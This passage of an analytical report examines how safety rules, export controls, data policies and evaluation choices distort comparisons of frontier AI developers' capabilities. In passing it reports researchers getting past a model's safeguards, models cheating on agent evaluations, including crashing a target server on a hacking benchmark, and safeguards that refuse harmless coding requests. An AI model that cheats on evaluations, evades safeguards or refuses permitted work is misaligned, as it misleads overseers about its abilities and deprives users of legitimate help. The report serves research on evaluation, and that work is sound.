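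The two sides also disagree about how dangerous Fable was. Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards to make it identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same flaws. The Commerce Department official in charge of export controls said the order reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

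On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, which let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use it. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security conditions that DW described. Fable 5 came back the next day (also reported in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It had been unavailable for 19 days.

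The order changed rankings even though the models stayed the same. During this period the Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu-Ultra, a system that divides work among other companies' models. It outperformed "all available models" on SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Fugu-Ultra was still slightly behind Fable 5, which was excluded from that comparison because nobody could use it.

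The product returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon technique. The classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding than before, so the product lost some usefulness in addition to being delayed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because OpenAI agreed to a government request. On 26 June, it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Batch reported that there were about 20 partners. OpenAI made the model generally available 13 days later, on 9 July.

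I would call OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 legally voluntary but only partly voluntary in practice. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before public release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The same order ruled out mandatory licensing, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official insisting that "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI said it would have preferred a different kind of release, and it agreed to this one while a government order kept its main rival's best model offline.

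The public's extra wait was 13 days, but the model was older than that. One software executive wrote on release day that he had been testing it for months, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the government, so the public version may differ somewhat from the preview.

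At the frontier's rate of improvement, a 13-day delay is equivalent to 0.6 index points and a 19-day delay to 0.9. Both are smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Delays this short matter mainly if the comparison is made during the restriction.

Legal restrictions can also change the gaps between developers when they apply only to particular companies. A 30-day wait for every developer would leave those gaps about the same, but the export-control directive sent to Anthropic affects only Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

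### Pausing training instead of release

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 also affected training. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

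*GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) reports that Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying users over the following days. The limited release came 27 days after the warning. The length of any delay is unknown because OpenAI never published the date on which it would otherwise have released the model.

A pause in training reduces what the developer itself can do at a given date because the better model doesn't exist yet, whereas a company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally. At the frontier slope, two weeks without any progress would mean a loss of about 0.6 index points. The true figure could be smaller, since other research continued, or larger, since many of OpenAI's experiments were still on hold in mid-August. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so its delay can't explain any weakness in the model released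 in September.

OpenAI also published a rare estimate of the extra computing that safeguards need. It estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (the computing a model uses to produce its outputs), though this varies a great deal between workloads. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 84% of the chips were generating answers. If monitoring added 20% to that part, the whole job would need about 17% more computing. Using the earlier conversion, needing 17% more computing for all training would set a developer back by about three and a half weeks if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

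Testing safeguards before release appears to be much cheaper. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million.

### Commercial delays

Some limits on access stem mainly from computing capacity rather than safety or law. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, at first only to a limited number of customers while it added capacity. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic gave no reason for this limit, but the most likely one is scarce computing capacity.

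Fear of being copied is harder to separate from concern about safety. Anthropic downgraded some requests to Fable 5 about building language models, partly because its terms forbid customers from creating competing systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also cited national security. Because both motives lead to the same filter, outsiders cannot tell how much of the limit is due to each.

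What ended a delay, or would end it, is often better evidence of its cause than what the company said at the time.

| Limit | Length | Who decided | What ended it or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Mythos-class model for the public | 63 days from announcement | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards |
| Fable 5 withdrawn | 19 days | US government, with Anthropic extending the limit to all users | A new classifier and an agreement with the government |
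| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 organisations | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request | More testing and meetings with officials |
| Reinforcement learning paused at OpenAI | 14 days | OpenAI | More secure research systems |
| Fast GPT-5.6 Sol limited to a few customers | Not published | OpenAI | More chips |

Anthropic voluntarily imposed the longest measured delay, so an analyst who adjusted only for government orders would have missed most of the delay in 2026.

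### Copyright, Europe and state safety laws

Other legal limits last longer but affect developers just as unevenly. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on training AI models with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the developer but warned that such training would be illegal in many circumstances because AI-written works could damage the market for the originals.

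Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement was thirty times the cost of the $50 million training run in the earlier examples, but it made no Claude model less capable. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to retrain its models. Half a million books at $30 each would have cost $15 million, so a developer can avoid pirate libraries at little expense if the books are for sale.

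A settlement can still affect later models if the company would otherwise have spent the money on computing. Only developers that rights holders sue successfully have to pay. Two companies could train on the same pirated books, and the one outside the reach of American courts might pay nothing.

European rules have mostly affected when models are released. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, but didn't launch it in the European Union until 13 July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. The 114-day delay was longer than any in the table. In 2026, Sakana offered its Fugu models only outside Europe. A delay in Europe costs the developer revenue there, but it doesn't change a global ranking, because evaluators elsewhere can test the model on the first day.

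State safety laws mainly cost developers money. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. The main expense is staff time, and developers have published little about how much time compliance takes. If twenty employees, each costing $500,000 a year, spent two months on a framework and its supporting reports, the total would be about $1.7 million.

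California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the estimate given earlier, Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 used about a quarter of the compute threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were also below it. A model can therefore be among the best without counting as a "frontier model" under the law. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold will cover fewer of the models it was written for.

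## Why a gap between two developers does not reveal the price of a constraint

Developers that accept more constraints often also have more money to spend on improving capability. A comparison between developers can therefore make a constraint appear to increase capability when it actually reduces it.

Suppose a model's score equals 10 times the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, minus 2 if its developer accepts a constraint. Rich developers have 1,000 units of compute and accept the constraint, so they score 10 × 3 − 2 = 28. Poor developers have 100 units and reject it, so they score 10 × 2 = 20. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that the constraint adds 8 points, although it subtracts 2.

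A developer with little compute that accepted the constraint would score 18, and comparing it with the other low-compute developers would show how much the constraint actually lowers the score. If no such developer exists, compute and the constraint always vary together, and we can't separate their effects using the scores alone.

### The general formula

Let S be a developer's score and let K be 1 if it accepts the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. X is something else that affects the score, such as the logarithm of compute. Then

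S = a + βK + γX + e

where a is a constant, β is the constraint's true effect (negative if it reduces capability), γ is how much one unit of X adds, and e covers influences unrelated to K or X. A comparison of average scores that ignores X gives, on average,

β + γδ

where δ is the average X of constrained developers minus that of unconstrained ones. In the example, β is −2, γ is 10 and δ is 3 − 2 = 1, so the comparison gives −2 + 10 = 8. Statisticians call γδ the omitted-variable bias. Each further confounder adds its own product of γ and δ.

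The sign of γδ gives the direction of the error. If constrained developers have more of something that raises scores, the constraint appears to reduce capability less than it does, or even to increase it. If they have less of it, the constraint appears to reduce capability more than it does. Several errors can also cancel out, so a plausible gap may still be wrong.

### Compute, recipes and staff

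The developers best known for safety practices are among the richest, and their greater compute tends to make those practices look less harmful to capability than they are. Strict data rules tend to look more harmful than they are, because the teams that have followed them most closely are academic and public ones with small budgets and less compute, such as the team behind Comma.

Adjusting for compute is difficult. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five large developers, but the totals include chips used to serve customers. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). The ratios between developers also change quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's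 threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

The most thorough attempt to separate compute from skill is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The researchers related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remaining differences to the individual models. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute figures for many large closed models are outside estimates, but the overall pattern held without them.

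Below the frontier, some developers' training recipes used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others'. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. By the team's equation, a 41-fold difference could separate a score of 35% from one of 65%. The data filter in the earlier example, with a compute multiplier of 1.22, would move a score of 50% by less than 2 percentage points.

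For the leading closed developers, the estimates are also very imprecise. Anthropic is estimated to be 8.7 times as efficient as small developers, but the reported standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.2 to nearly 400. The developer effect also includes the effect of any constraint that a company applies to all its models. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of a developer's secret sauce, so a company that distilled from a rival would look more skilled in this analysis than one that refused to.

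Compute and capability are only loosely connected in recent models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 7.6 times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, which was released a month later, but Grok 4 scored 2.9 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 used almost the same compute and were released within seven weeks of each other, but Kimi scored 2.2 points higher.

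Recipes also improve quickly within a company. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability in Meta's Llama family fell about fivefold a year, with a range of two to ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that many improvements help only at large scale. A developer with more compute may therefore gain more from the same idea than one with less, and adjusting for compute and recipes separately would not account for this.

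Companies' own efficiency claims are larger still. Magic, a small company developing coding models, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute. The factor ranged from 21 on mathematics papers to 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic also says its own efficiency has improved about 505-fold since late 2024. The company produced these figures using tests it designed, one of which included its own code. Magic says it uses no distillation in its reinforcement learning. Naively comparing it with DeepSeek, which US officials accuse of distilling American models, would suggest that avoiding distillation produces a 50-fold gain in efficiency.

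If good researchers prefer to work for a developer with strict safety practices, they may improve its training recipes and therefore its models, and the practices will seem to reduce capability less than they do. This benefit should be subtracted from the capability cost if dropping the practices would drive the researchers away.

Adjusting for staff numbers can also hide part of a constraint's effect on capability. When Anthropic moved people from other teams to work on safeguards, it had fewer people for everything else, and comparing it with a rival that had equally few capability researchers would leave out that loss. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure because AI agents are doing more of the work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month.

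### Model size, price and release date

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Luna scored 156.2, Terra 158.9 and Sol 161.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7, above Luna but below Terra and Sol. An analyst could therefore conclude that Anthropic's rules helped or hurt, depending on which OpenAI model they compared it with.

Comparing each company's best model favours the company willing to sell the most expensive product. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on another capability index, and Kimi K3 within three, at roughly a third of Fable's cost per task. The ranking might be different at equal cost. Comparing MAI-Thinking-1 with larger models probably overstates how much Microsoft's data rules reduce the model's capability.

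Newer models also have an advantage. Moonshot's best score on the index rose by 6.3 points on 16 July, when it released Kimi K3. That is about five months of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated in September, 14 points a year.

Whether to adjust for release date depends on the question. If a company finishes a model in March and releases it in July because of safety testing, the delay is one of the effects to count in a study of that testing. In a study of the company's copyright policy, the same delay is a confounder. Public release dates are even less informative when developers withhold some models.

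Epoch AI also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would correspond to almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so converting a gap from points to months adds another error.

### Test set-up

A test of an AI agent measures both the model and its scaffold or harness, the software that provides tools, manages memory and controls when the model stops. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That 9.5-point difference is larger than Kimi K2.6's 5.8-point lead over MAI-Thinking-1 on the same benchmark.

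*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an older programming leaderboard. Scores typically spanned 15.6 points when several scaffolds ran the same model, and 12.0 points when one scaffold ran several models. Even repeated submissions of the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points. In one case, the same model went from solving 198 of 500 tasks to solving 314 across successive versions of a scaffold.

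Not every benchmark is this sensitive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 research and development tasks with three harnesses each, and the models finished in the same order every time. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar model rankings were across different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results, with higher values meaning more similar rankings.

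Scores also depend on routine details of the test setup. Anthropic found with Terminal-Bench 2.0 that a strict memory limit on the test computer can stop a program that would otherwise have succeeded. Epoch AI warns that the service an evaluator uses to reach a model can change the model's score.

The comparison probably errs in favour of whoever publishes it. A company knows how to get the best from its own model and often takes rivals' scores from other sources. If the publisher is the constrained developer, the comparison therefore probably understates how much capability its constraint sacrifices. But refusals lower scores and undetected cheating raises them, which usually overstates how much capability behavioural limits sacrifice.

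### Contaminated and selectively reported benchmarks

A model may have seen a benchmark's tasks, or their solutions, during training. Suppose a developer's training data includes the answers to 40 of 500 test questions, and its model could have solved 20 of those 40 unaided. If the model remembers all 40 answers, its score rises by 4 percentage points. A developer whose data rules excluded the leaked answers would miss those 4 points even if its model were just as capable, so contamination makes data limits appear to reduce capability more than they do.

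OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on it, so if that estimate applies to the tasks the model attempted, at least 10 points of its score came from broken ones. A gap of a few points on such a test may partly reflect how models handle faulty tasks.

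Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high. Real variants share some of their errors, so the overestimate would be smaller. The practice favours developers that can afford to test many variants, and if those are the constrained ones, it hides some of the capability lost to the constraint.

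*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) checks, under stated assumptions, whether a published lead would survive this kind of hidden selection. If a lead fails the check, selection could explain it, but the failure doesn't show that the company did any hidden testing.

Outright exaggeration seems to be less of a problem. Epoch AI ran models released between 2023 and 2025 on the science test GPQA, and most of its scores closely matched those the developers had reported. But GPQA doesn't need a complicated scaffold, so this is only limited reassurance about tests of agents.

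### Developers keep the constraints that are cheap for them

Even if researchers removed every confounder, they could study a self-imposed constraint only at developers that had chosen to accept it. Suppose a rule would lower capability at four developers by 1, 2, 6 and 15 points, and each accepts it only if the loss is below 3 points. Researchers who measured the loss perfectly at the two developers that accepted the rule would find an average of 1.5 points. A law that applied the rule to all four would lower their capability by an average of 6 points.

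The estimate of 1.5 is right for the developers that volunteered but wrong as a forecast for the rest, which may have declined to volunteer because they had more to lose. Developers that are behind, for example, lose the most by choosing not to distill.

Developers can also drop a constraint once it puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 they had weakened or abandoned those pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says some of the companies made pausing conditional on what competitors do.

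A pledge like this has almost no effect on a developer while its models are far below the threshold, but near the threshold it could force the developer to give up its entire next model. If companies rewrite their pledges before that point, researchers will only ever observe the period when the pledges had almost no effect. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning is a rare exception, but it lasted only two weeks.

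Government orders avoid this problem because the developer doesn't choose them, but officials still decide which models to restrict. The export-control order of June 2026 applied to two of the most capable models. Anthropic likewise withheld Mythos Preview because of what it could do. When capability leads to restrictions, restricted models will be more capable than average, even if every restriction makes them less useful.

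### Bundled constraints

For a single model, Microsoft refused to distill, obeyed robots.txt, excluded piracy sites and kept AI-written text out of pre-training. Even a perfect adjustment for every other difference between two developers would give only the combined effect of these rules on capability. If that effect were a loss of 6 points, refusing to distill might account for 5 of them or for none.

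Adding more developers helps only if they adopt different combinations of constraints. A regression that estimates a baseline score and a separate effect for each of eight constraints has nine unknowns. With nine developers and no redundant constraints, it would fit any scores perfectly, even random ones, and leave no spare data for estimating the error or adjusting for compute.

The costs may not add up either. In this invented example, one company trains four models that differ only in two data rules.

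| | Books allowed | Books excluded |
|---|---|---|
| News sites allowed | 60 | 58 |
| News sites excluded | 57 | 50 |

Excluding books lowers the score by 2 points when news is available but by 7 when it isn't, because each source can partly replace the other. Excluding both lowers it by 10 points, twice the sum of their separate effects. The effect of each rule depends on whether the other also applies, and a company that follows both can't learn from its finished model how much it would gain by dropping only one.

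### Safety ratings and capability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most convenient public rating for testing whether careful developers fall behind. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. The table lists the companies' index scores, Epoch AI's score for the best model each company had released by that date, and Epoch AI's median estimates of computing capacity at the end of 2025.

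| Developer | Safety score (maximum 4.3) | Best capability score | Computing capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 157.7 | 1.19 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 161.7 | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 154.6 | 1.58 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 152.6 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 150.9 | — |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 153.6 | — |
| xAI | 0.65 | 152.1 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 149.2 | — |
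| Mistral | 0.33 | 142.5 | — |

The correlation between safety and capability is 0.84, and a straight line through the nine points rises by 5.3 index points for each extra safety point. If safety practices lowered capability by 2 index points per safety point, then by the omitted-variable formula confounders would have to add 7.3 index points per safety point to produce that slope. Compute is an obvious candidate, because the three developers with the best safety scores also have the most compute.

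With nine companies, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.41 to 0.97, and even that assumes the companies are a random sample, which they aren't. The correlation also depends on the cutoff date, and falls to 0.77 for the best models available by 13 August.

The institute chose companies partly by their position on the Arena leaderboard, which can itself create a correlation. In the opening example, suppose rich and poor developers were equally likely to accept the constraint. The constrained ones would score 28 and 18, the unconstrained ones 30 and 20, and the averages would differ by the correct 2 points. If a rating covered only developers scoring at least 20, it would exclude the one with 18. The constrained average would then be 28 and the unconstrained average 25, so the constraint would seem to add 3 points. The effect should be weaker here because the institute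 also considered investment and region, and kept DeepSeek although it was then outside the top ten.

Many of the index's 37 indicators cover practices that don't limit capability, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, which takes staff time but doesn't change a model. Companies can also earn credit by answering the institute's survey. The five that answered have the five highest scores, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't respond. A company with a large policy department may therefore get a better grade without giving up any more capability.

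Changes over time are more informative, because a company's lasting advantages cancel out. Eight of the nine companies also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Between 1 December and 3 June, companies whose safety scores held up better tended to gain more capability, with a correlation of 0.69. Without Meta, the correlation is 0.45, which could easily be chance among seven companies. Meta's safety score rose by 0.22. Its best capability score rose by 19.5 points, mostly because it had released Muse Spark, its first model on the capability index in a year. A new safety framework is very unlikely to explain that jump.

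These ratings make it hard to argue that good safety grades keep a developer from reaching the frontier. But they can't show whether the practices behind those grades lower a developer's score by 5 index points, leave it unchanged or raise it.

### Which research designs deserve the most trust

Four designs are available, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What it holds constant | Main weakness |
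|---|---|---|
| Ablation within one developer | Almost everything except the constraint | Usually small models |
| Before and after a policy shift | The developer's lasting traits | Other changes at the same time |
| Matched open models | Compute and test conditions | Different teams, data and recipes |
| Comparison between developers | Only what outsiders can measure | Every confounder in this section |

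Magic's procedure for choosing training methods is a good template for an ablation. The company tests each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it if the fitted curve suggests it will help at scale. A developer could test a data rule in the same way and learn whether the capability lost to the rule grows with model size. To separate the effects of two rules, it would need to train a model with both rules, with each rule alone, and with neither at each of the three sizes, which makes twelve models. This is affordable at small scale, but the results may be a poor guide to frontier models.

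Researchers can study a policy shift on a full-size model. Suppose a company drops a rule and gains 9 points over the next year, while similar companies that keep it gain 7. The 2-point difference estimates how much the rule was reducing capability, provided the companies would otherwise have improved at the same rate. That assumption often fails. A company may drop a rule because it is falling behind, and it may hire staff and buy more chips at the same time. A new data rule also has no effect until the next pre-training run.

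Small effects are hard to see this way. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new frontier model in early June 2026 ran from 158.9 to 166.9. That 8-point range would hide a 2-point drop caused by a rule, unless many companies changed the rule at different times.

Outsiders can pair similar open models, because they often know the compute and can run every model on the same test. But Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 were well matched on compute and date and still differed by 2.2 points, and no known difference in constraints explains the gap. One matched pair therefore can't reveal a capability loss of 1 or 2 points. Twenty pairs might, if the constrained models didn't also share some other trait. Researchers who match on compute should leave out distilled models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does, because part of those models' ability comes from compute that someone else used.

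Comparing leading developers is still useful for finding questions. For example, MAI-Thinking-1's weak command-line score suggested that training environments were missing, and an ablation could test that explanation.

### Who gains from a small or a large estimate

Most estimates come from people with an interest in the result. A company that advertises clean data or strict safety benefits if customers believe these do not make its models less capable. The same company may prefer a large estimate of the lost capability when a government proposes to make its voluntary rule compulsory. In licence negotiations, developers benefit from low estimates of what copyrighted text adds to a model, and rights holders from high ones. A developer accused of distillation would like the gain from distillation to look small, while officials who want tighter controls would like it to look large.

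Researchers who invent a new method for reducing the safety tax have little reason to tune the standard method carefully, because their own method looks more impressive if the standard one does great damage to capabilities. Magic may also have had a reason to report a large efficiency gain, since its announcement of a 50-fold gain ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

Statements against a source's interest therefore deserve extra weight. Microsoft had a strong incentive to say that its rules did not limit its model's capabilities, but it conceded that distillation is the faster way to acquire abilities and disclosed that the model's reasoning had worsened during safety training.

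## How to adjust a comparison, step by step

Correcting for only one confounder can make a comparison worse, because the error it removes may have been offsetting another. An analyst should therefore first decide what the comparison is for, then make every adjustment needed for that purpose.

### Choosing the question

A hospital choosing a model for immediate use has no reason to adjust the comparison, because it gets the model as sold, whether a weak answer comes from a shortage of chips or from a rule about training data. Someone asking which developer has the stronger methods has to remove the effects of compute and constraints, since neither is a sign of skill.

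A developer considering dropping a rule needs to know only the effect of that rule and how long removing it would take. Switching off a classifier takes very little time, but undoing a data filter requires a new pre-training run. Microsoft's latest pre-training run took 38 days, not counting post-training.

| Question | Adjust for | Score to use where safeguards intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is best to use now? | Nothing | Whatever the customer would receive |
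| Which developer has the stronger methods? | Compute, constraints and release delay | The model with its safeguards off |
| What could a developer do without a constraint? | That constraint, and the time needed to change course | The model with only that safeguard off |

The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Claude Fable 5 on the science test GPQA Diamond, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch. Fable scored 93.18%, in second place, when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. It scored 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures. The higher score is right for customers who have turned on this fallback and the lower one for customers who haven't, but neither is a good measure of Anthropic's methods.

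### The procedure

Comparing two developers' methods takes all seven steps:

1. Fix the measure and the date before looking at the results.
2. Rescore refusals and cheating.
3. Place both models on one scale and express the gap in months.
4. Subtract what the difference in compute explains.
5. Subtract a range for each constraint, based on experiments within one developer.
6. Subtract the difference in release delay.
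7. Report what is left unexplained, as a range.

### Fixing the measure and the date

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were held-out tests that the model was unlikely to have seen in training.

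Public and private tests often show different gaps between models. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

The result of a comparison also depends on its date. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, but the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months. An analyst who is free to choose the date can therefore get very different answers, and should either set the date in advance or average over a year.

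### Rescoring refusals and cheating

For a comparison of methods, the best remedy for refusals is a version of the model without safeguards, such as the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave METR. Without such access, an evaluator can compare both models on the tasks where no safeguard was triggered. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by 2 points overall but by only 1 point on the tasks Fable had answered itself, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. This method works poorly when few such tasks remain. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks on one benchmark, SRE Bench. Counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.9% to 10.7%.

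Cheating can matter even more. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

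The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the doubling time of this measure at four to five months, so the choice of rule shifts the model's estimated position by about a year and a half or more of progress. METR (2026) considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

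Preventing cheating is better than rescoring the affected runs afterwards. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, recommends closing loopholes, stating clear rules in the prompt and searching the logs after the runs. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's logs and found that in at least 4.8% of the runs on one hacking benchmark, the model had succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

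### Placing both models on one scale

CAISI uses item response theory, as Epoch AI does, but with the same slope for every task. It gives its five subject areas equal weight and controls the token budget and the scaffold. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

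A single scale hides specialisation. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A developer can therefore appear months further ahead or behind depending on which tests go into the scale. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version it appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks. If two reasonable scales give such different results, the analyst should run the whole procedure on both.

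### Compute, constraints and delay

The relevant compute is what went into the finished model, including post-training, but outsiders often have only rough estimates of a company's total capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The top of that range is 1.5 times the bottom, a difference equal to about two months of growth if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

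The value of extra compute also seems to vary with model size. Mertens and colleagues estimated that tripling compute would raise a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) to about 59%. For the larger models from major developers, their estimate implies a rise to only 56%.

A constraint can lower scores much more on some tasks than on others, so the range for it should come from tasks like those in the chosen measure. When Fable 5 returned in July with an added classifier, the evaluation company Mercor ran its tests again. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the score for diagnosing faults in running software fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while the score for connecting software systems fell from 61.3% to 59.3%. On a separate test of office-style agent work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

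Analysts also have to avoid subtracting the same loss twice. If they have already replaced refused answers or tested the model with safeguards off, they have removed the classifier's effect and should not subtract it again. The same applies to release delay if they measured the gap between the dates the developers finished their models.

### A worked example

This example uses invented developers and numbers. Developer A follows a strict data rule and tests its models for longer before release. Developer B does neither, has three times as much compute, and leads by 8 months. Effective compute grows tenfold a year.

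B's extra compute explains 12 × log(3) / log(10) = 5.7 months of the gap. Experiments inside A suggest that the data rule has a compute multiplier between 1.0 and 1.3, which is worth 0 to 1.4 months. According to A's records, A waits 1 to 2 months longer than B to release a model.

| | Months |
|---|---|
| Gap between the public models | 8.0 |
| Explained by compute | 5.7 |
| Explained by the data rule | 0 to 1.4 |
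| Explained by release delay | 1 to 2 |
| Unexplained | −1.1 to +1.3 |

A positive remainder would mean that B has stronger methods than A, and a negative one would mean the reverse. The range includes both positive and negative values, so we don't know which developer has the stronger methods. In terms of compute, B's methods get between 19% less and 28% more out of each operation than A's. Luck could easily produce a difference that small, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same company.

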